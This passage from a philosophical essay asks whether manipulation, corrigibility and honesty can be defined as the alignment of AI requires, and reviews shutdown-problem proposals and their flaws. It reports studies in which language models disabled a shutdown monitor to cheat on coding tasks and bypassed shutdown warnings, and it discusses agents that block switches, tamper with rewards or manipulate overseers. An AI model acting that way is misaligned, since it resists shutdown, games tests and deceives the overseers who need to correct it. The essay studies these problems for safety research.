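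A more attractive proposal is that an AI should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but would undermine the most important use of advanced AI, which is to discover difficult truths and explain them. A good teacher notices when a student is confused and plans how to help, so the teacher cares what the student ends up believing, and those beliefs affect what the student wants.

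Other candidates fail to exclude manipulation. Under Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", something is an agent if its results are easier to predict than the actions that lead to them. Someone brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips is still an agent if they make clever plans to get them. Game theory mostly takes people's goals as given, so it does little to distinguish good ways of changing them from bad ones. Byrnes also rejects attainable utility preservation, a proposal for limiting an AI's side effects, because it treats people's choices as if they had no earlier causes.

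Jacob Cannell's proposal relies on an AI learning to protect its own power to act and then extending the idea to people. Byrnes doubts that the idea would carry over. An AI that wants paperclips will resist manipulation only because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People often don't know what they want in the long run, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with how they find out.

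The remaining candidates rely on human judgement. An AI could try to move people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring, but he isn't sure such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train a brain-like AI to care about it. Alternatively, an AI could learn which conversations people consider good and have only those. Byrnes sees this as giving up on a definition, and it doesn't remove the original worry, because the AI could slowly change what people consider good.

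One objection is that people manage to help each other without manipulation, even though they have the same confused concept of it. Byrnes replies that a very capable AI would plan with an accurate model of people, in which they respond to their surroundings like any other physical system. The concept of manipulation would have no place in that model, so it wouldn't restrain the AI's plans. He compares this to an engineer who sees the moon seem to follow her as she walks at night, but uses a different and accurate model to plan lunar missions. People who are good at influencing others seldom restrain themselves much either, and they call what they do inspiration or leadership.

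The review of candidates is more persuasive than the diagnosis. Even if we do imagine an uncaused will, kinds of influence may differ in ways unrelated to it. Klenk's definition, which Byrnes doesn't discuss, depends on why the influencer chose a method. It correctly excludes the teacher, who cares what the student ends up believing but chooses an explanation because it reveals the reasons for that belief. Byrnes could fairly reply that "reasons" is no clearer than "manipulation". Whether something is a reason for Tonya to stay depends partly on what she wants, and Irving may be trying to change what she wants.

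### Wentworth's reply

In a comment on the post, John Wentworth argued that a True Name for non-manipulation probably exists, because any general intelligence would need one internally. Wentworth's best explanation of how general intelligence is possible is that problems divide into smaller problems. A general problem-solver can pass each part to a copy of itself, which can divide it again. But a copy working on one part might do better by taking over a copy working on another. If the copies kept overwriting each other's goals, the system could never solve anything complicated. A powerful AI must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that different intelligent systems would arrive at much the same method, but admits that the argument doesn't show what that method is.

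Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Suppose you want to look nice this evening and your wool sweater is wet. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. You don't use that setting, because you keep the wish to look nice in the back of your mind while you think about drying. Byrnes compares this to examining one corner of a large painting without forgetting the rest. On this view, the only lesson for AI is the obvious one that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would bother the supervisor.

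Wentworth replied that you are more likely to get so absorbed in the drying problem that you forget about looking nice, as people do all the time. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but thinks people later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter argued that Wentworth's point doesn't depend on separate parts. Someone planning to buy food may set a reminder, but won't consider making himself vomit so that he gets hungrier and buys more. We don't know what stops people from treating their later selves as objects to manipulate.

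Wentworth's argument gives some reason to expect a solution to the internal problem, but that solution may not help with people. A part of a larger system gets its goal from that system, so a rule against overwriting other parts' goals might be enough for the internal problem. The same rule applied to Tonya would forbid good advice that changes her mind about the job, as Harms's stopgap would. People also often get lost in a subgoal, which suggests that a mind can be generally intelligent even if its solution to the internal problem is rather unreliable.

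### Manipulation and the five tests

Manipulation does no better than knowledge on most of the tests, and worse on one. Definitions based on secrecy, trickery and pressure give different verdicts on both nagging and Iago's behaviour. Each faces counterexamples, and Klenk's definition avoids many of them only by widening the concept. Their key terms, such as "bypass", "faulty", "harm" and "reasons", are about as unclear as "manipulation" itself. Epistemologists at least agree that knowledge requires truth, whereas Ackerman denies that any of the typical features she lists is necessary for manipulation, so a squeezing argument lacks the agreed necessary condition it needs.

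The related concept of influence has produced much more useful results than manipulation has. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define a system as influencing someone's preferences if it changes the probabilities of that person's future states of mind from what they would be if the system did nothing. They use this definition to prove a theorem about people who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the change would raise the average real-time reward in the long run, a system that maximizes that reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. The theorem holds whether the system is corrupting the person or educating them. Because influence includes both, developers can't simply prohibit it.

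Developers can prohibit narrower things than manipulation, such as false urgency, or avoid rewarding a system for the time people spend with it. Such rules are fairly easy to check, but a list of forbidden tactics may not restrain a system that still has the goal of influencing its users. Gemini, for example, was about as effective at changing people's minds on policy when it wasn't instructed to use manipulative cues as when it was.

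## Corrigibility

English speakers used "know", "lie" and "manipulate" for centuries before anyone tried to define them. "Corrigible" is an old word for "correctable", but its technical sense dates only from 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* presented corrigibility as a new problem area. In this sense, an AI system is corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though agents with goals usually have reasons to resist.

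An agent with a goal has a reason to resist being shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent has a similar reason to resist having its goal replaced, because the old goal will then probably go unmet. Developers want corrigible systems because they expect to make mistakes about goals and need to be able to fix them.

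This purpose changes what counts as a counterexample. Gettier's cases count against a definition of knowledge because readers are unwilling to say that Smith knows. Few people have a settled habit of calling things corrigible. A case counts against a definition of corrigibility if a system could satisfy the definition even though its developers could not stop or fix it, or if satisfying the definition would make the system useless.

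### Five conditions for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out at least four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell someone. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

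Nobody knew how to formalize all of this, so they studied the smaller problem of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. They looked for a function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
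3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to deceive its programmers or block the shutdown button. They reject the obvious approach of adding penalties for doing so, because the agent would still gain from misleading people. It would therefore search for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

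### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI rigged with explosives. If the AI minds being blown up, it has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for finishing a warehouse, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button first. If the reward for shutting down is 0, the robot's expected reward is 50. It would therefore block the button even at a penalty of 10, because that would leave it with 90. If the reward for shutting down is 200, the robot has an incentive to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that a robot that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it.

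The payoff for shutting down therefore has to match what the agent would otherwise expect, and it has to keep matching as circumstances change. Let N be the utility from the normal goal, S the utility from shutting down properly, and a the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. Utility indifference then sets the agent's total utility U as follows:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

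U = S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The second part of f cancels the value the agent expects from S, and the first part replaces it with the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. Each action then has the same expected value whether or not someone presses it, so the agent won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press.

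Unfortunately, the robot won't make any sacrifice to keep the button working either. If it has to write software for its cranes, and software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, it will write software that ignores the button.

| Software | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes obey the button | 99 | 100 | −1 | 99 |
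| Cranes ignore the button | 100 | 0 | +100 | 100 |

The robot prefers cranes that ignore the button, whether or not it expects a press. Raising the reward for a proper shutdown from 100 to a million doesn't change this, because f falls by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as one of the technique's aims, so the technique fails by its own standard.

Soares and colleagues used a coin toss to show another problem. An agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of N given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. In effect, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and treats arranging a press after a bad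 outcome as a way of preventing that outcome.

They think a different kind of conditional reasoning might deal with the coin. The cranes are a harder problem because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent has to use some resources to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and nobody has said how much. The amount can't be unlimited, since the agent might then spend all its time checking that it can still shut down. "Shut down" also needs a definition. A robot halfway through constructing a building could stop its cranes at once, with their loads in the air, or it could spend days taking the building apart.

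### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an agent that has an incentive to allow correction, rather than being indifferent to it. In their off-switch game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The AI's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop the action if it is bad.

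The incentive to wait can disappear if the AI is confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose the action has a 95% chance of being good, and the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Acting at once is now worth 9, and waiting only 8.5. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to wait.

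Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and plan to complain if it does anything alarming. The AI may not know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and may try to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if its programmers correctly described what it should be uncertain about, and corrigibility was meant for the case in which they got that description wrong.

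Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's definition from 2023, called shutdown instructability, includes the person as well as the agent. In Nayebi's restatement it has three parts:

- **Obedience.** If the person says stop, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance.** The person says stop whenever, on the information available, stopping looks better than continuing.
- **Caution.** Shutting down immediately does no harm on average.

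Carey and Everitt proved that the person then loses nothing on average. If continuing looks worse than stopping, the person says stop, the agent obeys, and stopping does no harm.

Shutdown instructability and the five conditions of Soares and colleagues disagree about some cases. An agent that always obeys its button meets the first of the five conditions even if its overseer is asleep, but it isn't shutdown instructable, because that requires a vigilant overseer. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent in the off-switch game. An agent might wait for permission and then carry out a disastrous plan that its overseer approved, or it might disable its switch and do a lot of good. The five conditions are about keeping control, while shutdown instructability is about what people gain from having it.

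### Preferences that ignore the length of a life

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley leaves out the condition about successors and calls the rest an engineering problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes Thornley's three theorems as showing that agents that satisfy modest-looking conditions often try to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get someone to press it, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

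In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the first theorem and its six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. The agent prefers a higher chance of a better result, is indifferent to swapping equally good prospects within a gamble, and plans by predicting its own later choices. It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about the results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one.

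The theorem does not rule out agents that have no preference either way. In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers six coins to five if both lives last five steps, but it has no preference between any five-step life and any two-step life. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would start to prefer the longer life if someone added a coin to it.

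With some further assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent will ignore how likely each length is. Suppose it could bribe a guard with one coin to make shutdown less likely. The bribe would leave it with one coin fewer whether its life lasts two steps or five. Because the bribe is worse at every length, the agent doesn't pay it.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad also describes a small grid game in which the agent has two steps before shutdown, but can get three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both of the game's coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents on Thornley's plan, and want them to choose at random between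 early and delayed shutdown, however many coins they could collect by delaying.

This is a real drawback, but much of it follows from what Thornley wants. People were worried about agents that extend their lives whenever there is more to collect. The drawback is harder to accept when the overseers would have been happy for the agent to continue. Hudson worries about a different problem, that an agent that ignores how likely each possible lifespan is will treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

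### Ranked objectives and designated channels

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and get zero reward from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Some outcomes that people consider catastrophic also give positive reward. An agent therefore gets more total reward by tampering, or even by staying in a catastrophe, than by shutting down.

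Nayebi therefore uses five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the five weights are 70, 30, 25, 21 and 1. An agent that acts without permission scores −1 instead of +1 on the first objective and so loses 140 points. It could gain at most 121 points from the other four, so it waits. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round then meets every condition except the one about successors, and extends the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and build other agents. If the system learns the objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation still has an upper limit, which falls as the errors get smaller.

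The guarantees depend on narrow definitions. Nayebi counts an agent as truthful if every sentence it produces is literally true of the situation. The agent could therefore get permission for a bad plan by telling carefully chosen truths, much as Mary misled John about Valentino. The task objective gives it a reason to do so, and no higher-priority objective forbids it unless the designers listed such influence as a side effect.

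Under Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the agent were certain to keep that goal through every update from designated channels. The definition doesn't mention truth or side effects. Hudson also shows how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. For example, a robot can walk straight to a target worth 10, past a spot where it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. It can also take a detour that lowers its score by 1 and press a button that blocks such requests. Either way, it decides in advance whether to accept or refuse any request. Hudson's method scores each route by its value if the robot refused, then adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting.

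| Choice | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now walks straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. It receives its score as soon as it chooses and doesn't consider later scores, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal. It also has no reason to build the arm in the coin example, because the scores are calculated as if it would ignore the button anyway.

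The cranes are still a problem, for the same reason. If the score assumes that the robot refuses every request, software that obeys the button has no advantage and takes longer to write. Hudson's extension penalizes creating incorrigible agents, but it assumes we already have a list of the actions that create them. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent might block its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

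In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them Hudson's version of the goal, the figure fell to 1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the definition, because corrigibility makes a bad goal easier to fix without making it good.

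### Corrigibility as the only goal

Condition 5 gives the agent a normal goal, which gives it a reason to resist. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose leaving out that goal. Their agent's only aim is to empower its principal, a particular person or group, to understand, correct and control it. It carries out orders because ignoring them would weaken the principal's control.

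Potham and Harms explain corrigibility with examples that developers could use in training. An agent told to throw away all the food in a pantry isn't corrigible if it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing some other aim. An agent that finds a refrigerator open, closes it and tells the principal is corrigible, because the principal can easily open the door again but can't make spoiled food fresh. An agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust isn't corrigible either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, instead distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to legitimate authority, from submissive ones, which follow even malicious instructions.

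Max Harms had earlier tried to express empowerment as a formula. Roughly, a person's power is how much better things go, by her standards, when her actions reflect her own values than when they reflect values picked at random. In Harms's example, a queen orders dinner and rates the dishes from −100 to 100. Her power is about 31 if her servants follow her order 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always follow it. If they ignore her orders and work out her favourite dish from her face, her power is 0, even though she gets that dish every time.

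An AI could increase someone's power, in this sense, by changing her values. Harms therefore multiplied empowerment by a term that penalizes such changes, the stopgap that Byrnes criticized. Harms admits that this penalty would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy, and that he doesn't know how to separate such influence from the kind people should fear.

He later withdrew the formula because of a worse fault. It subtracts a term for how well things go when the orders come from other values, so an AI can raise the result by making things go terribly in that case. A powerful enough AI would do best by ruining the world whenever a person's orders match that person's values, which they usually do. None of the researchers who had read the formula seem to have noticed this.

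### A narrower problem

Thorstad asks for much less than Harms does. Thorstad's "catastrophic shutdown problem" covers only cases where an agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably permanent. In those cases, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. In other cases, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the condition against causing shutdown because it may be good for an agent heading for catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

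According to Thorstad, nobody has shown that this narrower problem is hard. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone asks it to stop, but being asked can give the agent reasons to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent with some respect for people's wishes will also care about the request itself.

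Thorstad thinks the experimental evidence is thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models then available, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. None of Schlatter's tasks involved serious harm.

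Strawson might say that Thorstad has changed the subject. The narrower definition is the right one for Thorstad's own question of whether the difficulty of shutdown supports fears of extinction, because those fears concern only catastrophic cases. It is much less useful to developers, who also need to correct models that pose no risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, needed to correct one model that flattered people and another that kept mentioning goblins.

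An agent may also fail to recognize the stated circumstances. A shutdown request matters most when the overseer suspects a disaster and the agent is sure there won't be one. An agent trained to comply only in the stated circumstances would then ignore the request. An agent that complies with every request also meets Thorstad's definition, but the restriction to catastrophes makes no difference to its behavior.

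Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. They discuss the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, and conclude that this problem isn't so serious. That is plausible if the AI can reach the button itself, but if it can't, frightening people may be the quickest way to get shut down, so the condition that Thorstad dropped is still needed.

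### Whether the notion has a simple core

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong, has suggested that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core. A corrigible agent would see itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and possibly wrong in ways it can't detect, so it would want them to check its work. The rules about buttons, repairs and successors would follow from this. Yudkowsky also thinks this outlook runs counter to goal-directed reasoning, so training is unlikely to produce it by accident. Nobody has put the idea into mathematical form, and Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not even close to formalizing an agent that understands it might be flawed.

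Paul Christiano thinks developers may not need an exact definition of corrigibility. He argues that a roughly corrigible agent will help people find and fix its remaining faults, so each correction should bring it closer to what they want. Developers would then only need the initial agent to fall within a broad range of possible agents.

Stuart Armstrong is less hopeful. In his 2018 essay *The limits of corrigibility*, he imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through the family photographs before deciding which grandnephews to favour in his will. The valet could determine the outcome just by choosing which albums go on top. Showing a representative selection seems fairer, but it can still be unclear which version of the employer the valet should keep in control. The old man might say he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit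 it after gentle coaxing. Or he might be becoming senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers wrongly.

Armstrong concedes that an AI could learn to avoid obvious threats and tricks. But if it could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be enough. We would have to judge its influence by the outcome for people, which requires knowing what they really value. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility is part of the problem of working out human values, though weaker versions can still be useful along the way.

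Christiano replied in the comments that one can ask what the AI is trying to do instead of judging its methods or results. If it says it is trying to change his mind about something, he can tell it to stop. If it hides this, he can ask further questions, and it will have to tell more and more lies to keep it hidden. Christiano expects no unclear cases between an AI that accepts such corrections and one that lies on that scale.

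Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say, "I am helping you write your will." Another commenter described an AI that is always honest but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It could persuade someone of a false view without saying anything suspicious, and that person would then correct the AI according to that view. Christiano accepted that the AI should answer to the user's current values and that it can change them. He doesn't expect corrigibility to prevent every moral mistake.

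That concession makes the dispute smaller than it first looks. Christiano's test could expose an AI with a hidden aim, but it doesn't settle what an AI without one should do for the old man. Harms had relied on Christiano's broad region but has since become more doubtful about it too. Two systems can behave almost equally well when people try to correct them and still be very different inside, so turning one into the other might require building a new system, not just adjusting the old one.

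### Shutdown behaviour and corrigibility on the five tests

Two of Hudson's results, about goals that also let people interrupt an action partway through, come closest to a squeezing argument here. If the agent has enough actions to choose from, every such goal must score an action without regard to its consequences. The goals Hudson constructs do this, and no corrigible goal does better by the original standard when the agent is sure to keep its goal. But other goals might meet the same requirement, and both results are about Hudson's formal definition. Someone would still have to show that this definition matches what developers want from a shutdown button.

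| Test | Shutdown behaviour | Corrigibility as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Partly passes. Most definitions require obedience and no resistance, but they disagree about causing shutdown and about the overseer's part. | Fails. Definitions disagree about an agent that refuses a malicious order. |
| 2. Counterexamples | Too early to say. Utility indifference failed, and the newer proposals have had little scrutiny. | Fails. The most direct attempt at a formula rewarded ruining the world. |
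| 3. Coinciding conditions | Not yet. The closest results concern one formal definition. | Fails. Accepting shutdown is close to necessary, but nobody has an agreed sufficient condition. |
| 4. Clear terms | Mostly passes in models with a button. "Shut down" is unclear for a system with cranes and successors. | Fails. "Manipulate", "legitimate" and "flaw" all need definitions. |
| 5. Useful results | Partly passes. Theorems rest on the definitions, and some methods work in small games and in prompts. | Mostly fails. The theorems cover only parts of it. |

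A lack of counterexamples to a definition of corrigibility would mean little at present. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in 2025 that practically nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. By contrast, thousands of philosophers have had a chance to attack each definition of knowledge.

Shutdown behaviour can be defined in clearer terms, partly because the best proposals never define manipulation. Hudson's agent has no reason to talk an overseer out of pressing the shutdown button if doing so takes any effort, whether or not that counts as manipulation. But this approach covers only influence over updates and shutdown. An agent tasked with keeping Tonya from moving away could accept every shutdown request and still frighten her with stories about burglars.

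## The argument from knowledge to alignment, premise by premise

It is tempting to treat the long record of failure with knowledge as a forecast for the much shorter record in alignment. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Able people tried for decades to define knowledge, and they failed.
2. The cause lies in the concept or in the method, because nobody can blame a lack of effort.
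3. Honesty, manipulation and corrigibility share that cause.
4. Aligning an AI requires the kind of definition that philosophers failed to find.

If all four are true, alignment will probably fail.

Luke Muehlhauser came close to this argument in *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (2011). He compares much of moral philosophy to a quarrel about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. One person means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in someone's mind, so they agree about everything that happens in the forest. Muehlhauser cites the literature on knowledge as a famous example of similarly fruitless analysis. Yet he also thinks a good deal depends on what people mean by "right". Someone who wants to do the right thing, but can't say what "right" means, needs help to work out what lies behind the question. He thinks building a "Friendly AI" requires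 the same work.

Muehlhauser wanted to study the mental processes that lead people to ask moral questions, instead of testing definitions against cases. So he accepted the first premise and blamed the method, but he did not conclude that the work would fail. On his view, a better method could still succeed.

### Failures that stay in philosophy

In *Conceptual analysis without concepts*, Max Deutsch calls the inference from past failures the "Bad Track-Record Objection" and lists Stich, Machery and Huemer among the philosophers who have used it against conceptual analysis. Muehlhauser states an extreme version in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, claiming that philosophers have not produced one successful, non-trivial analysis in over a century.

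In judging a record that bad, we should consider that some concepts stop being treated as philosophy once somebody defines them well. Eighteenth-century mathematicians calculated slopes using quantities that shrank to nothing, which the philosopher George Berkeley mocked as "the ghosts of departed quantities". Later mathematicians replaced these quantities with a definition of a limit. A function f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if, for every distance ε greater than zero, there is a distance δ greater than zero such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a, but not equal to it. Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, counts this as substantive progress and not just a clearer use of a word, because limits have many roles in mathematics, such as characterizing continuous functions. Students now learn the definition in calculus courses, and few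 of them think of it as philosophy. Computability, once defined, similarly became part of computer science.

This biases the record. Suppose philosophers start with 100 unclear concepts, and 40 of them eventually get good definitions and move into mathematics and science. A survey of the concepts philosophers still argue about would find 60 failures and no successes, although the true success rate was 40%.

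A list of successes is biased too. People remember Turing's definition of computability because it worked, while hardly anyone outside logic remembers primitive recursion, which left out some computable functions. The objection also gives more reason to expect a definition for some alignment concepts than for others. Augustine was already trying to define lying around 395, so honesty is one of the concepts that remained unsettled after easier ones were defined. Corrigibility in its technical sense is too recent for anyone to have placed it in either group.

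How badly philosophers failed to define knowledge also depends on how much weight we should give to verdicts about cases. Deutsch agrees with Weatherson that a good enough theory can overrule even strong and widespread intuitions, but doesn't think justified true belief is such a theory. The first premise is therefore true by the usual standard. But it describes only one concept, which people chose as an example because attempts to define it famously failed.

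### Four explanations with different predictions

The second premise is that the cause lies in "the concept or the method". That phrase covers several explanations, which lead to different predictions about alignment.

| Why knowledge has no agreed definition | What this predicts for alignment concepts |
|---|---|
| Knowledge is primitive (Williamson) | Very little. Other concepts could still have definitions, perhaps in terms of knowledge. |
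| People's habits with a word are too irregular for a short definition (Huemer) | Failure for everyday honesty and manipulation, but not for new technical concepts |
| Trading small examples is a poor method (Glymour and colleagues, on causation) | Failure by that method, and possibly success by another |
| A condition that doesn't guarantee truth leaves room for luck (Zagzebski) | Trouble wherever a system can meet the definition without providing what people wanted from it |

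A defender of the argument can't use all four explanations at once. If knowledge is primitive, for example, the history of attempts to define it is a special case and gives little evidence about defining honesty. Huemer's explanation supports the third premise best, but it doesn't cover words that people learn through a definition.

Muehlhauser's explanation concerns how brains store concepts, so it doesn't rule out a definition of knowledge, just as it doesn't rule out the chemical definition of water. Deutsch argues that a philosopher who asks what knowledge is wants to learn about knowledge itself, not anyone's concept of it. But chemists had something definite to discover about water, and people disagree about whether there is anything similar to discover about manipulation.

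Byrnes's recent case against a definition of manipulation might seem to support the third premise. But Byrnes blames a mistaken picture of free will, and nothing in Gettier's story of the ten coins depends on free will. If Byrnes is right, manipulation resists definition for a reason of its own, and the history of knowledge adds nothing to the case. Byrnes also considers a parallel that should make pessimists more cautious. Temperature is a useful concept only to observers who can't track every particle, yet physicists define it precisely. A concept can therefore depend on our limited view of things without being confused. (Byrnes doubts that this would help to separate manipulation from good advice.)

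Some researchers hope that alignment concepts will be like computation. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the mathematical study of agents, takes computer science as its model. Computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could reason about it without studying each new material. The essay suggests that agents may be similar. The hope is most reasonable for shutdown behaviour, which researchers can describe with buttons, actions and payoffs, and which did better on the five tests than honesty or manipulation. The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for manipulation and for honesty as a whole, but weak for shutdown behaviour.

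### Making do with less than a full definition

Epistemologists wanted conditions that fit every possible case, but developers may not need them. For example, nobody had to define corrigibility to build a Go program that can beat any human player and does nothing to stop people from switching it off.

*Conceptual Engineering*, another essay on LessWrong, recommends asking what problem a concept should solve before asking for its definition. The essay describes an imaginary community where clay soil is always dark and sandy soil is always light. Gardeners care about drainage and artists care about colour, but both use the same two names. If somebody digs up light-coloured clay, the gardeners and the artists will disagree about what to call it. Studying the word won't settle the disagreement, but each group can easily define it for its own purposes.

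The essay is scathing about Chalmers but nearly agrees with him on this point. Chalmers recommends listing the roles we want something to play and finding out what can play each one. For free will, one role is to make people morally responsible for what they do. Suppose someone proves that "free will" just means the ability to do what one wants. An opponent can accept this and still deny that free will in that sense makes anyone responsible, so the proof doesn't settle anything they were arguing about.

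Honesty has several roles as well. Programmers want to rely on an agent's report of what it did, customers don't want to be misled by carefully selected truths, and safety researchers want to question a model about its aims. Developers could use a different explication for each role, so the fourth premise is too strong as it stands.

They could also settle for a sufficient condition, which would guarantee honesty without covering all honest behaviour. But a condition strict enough to be safe may exclude most of the systems people want. Suppose a coding agent may report on its work only by copying lines from the log. It can't misquote the log, but it can leave out the line where a test failed. If it has to copy the whole log, it can't leave anything out, but the report saves its user no reading. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with manipulation, where the strictest notion of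 alignment often required a recommender to do nothing.

Some strict rules are both useful and easy to check, such as a rule that a report must list every failed test. This rule works because someone can specify in advance what the report must include, which nobody can do for conversation in general.

A definition can also be slightly wrong without doing much harm, provided that it is never very wrong. Suppose a measure M is always within ε of the true value. Then the option with the highest M is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because M can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. For example, if a score out of 100 is never off by more than 3 points and the winning option scores 90, that option is worth at least 87, and no other option is worth more than 93. The loss is at most 6 points, however hard a system searches. But this guarantee requires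 the error bound to hold in every case. Developers can check a measure on ordinary cases, but a strong optimizer may find cases unlike any they checked.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI can't meet this requirement because people's preferences are vague and leave many unusual cases undecided. Any formal objective will therefore omit something, and nobody can measure how large the errors get.

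They add that even a perfect objective would not produce a perfect system, for three reasons. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour exactly, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. For example, a program trained to recognize insects may partly learn to recognize the leaves behind them, and fail when an insect is somewhere else. Likewise, a model trained on an exact definition of honesty might learn something that only correlates with honesty in the training data.

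Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit on optimization itself. Their point about training is sound, and it means a definition can't be enough on its own. Their claim that every objective must be wrong is convincing for human preferences as a whole, but not for something as narrow as a list of failed tests. They also treat the worst kind of Goodhart failure as a plausible default, mainly because errors could grow in so many directions. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the errors are large.

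### Gettier cases and exploited measures

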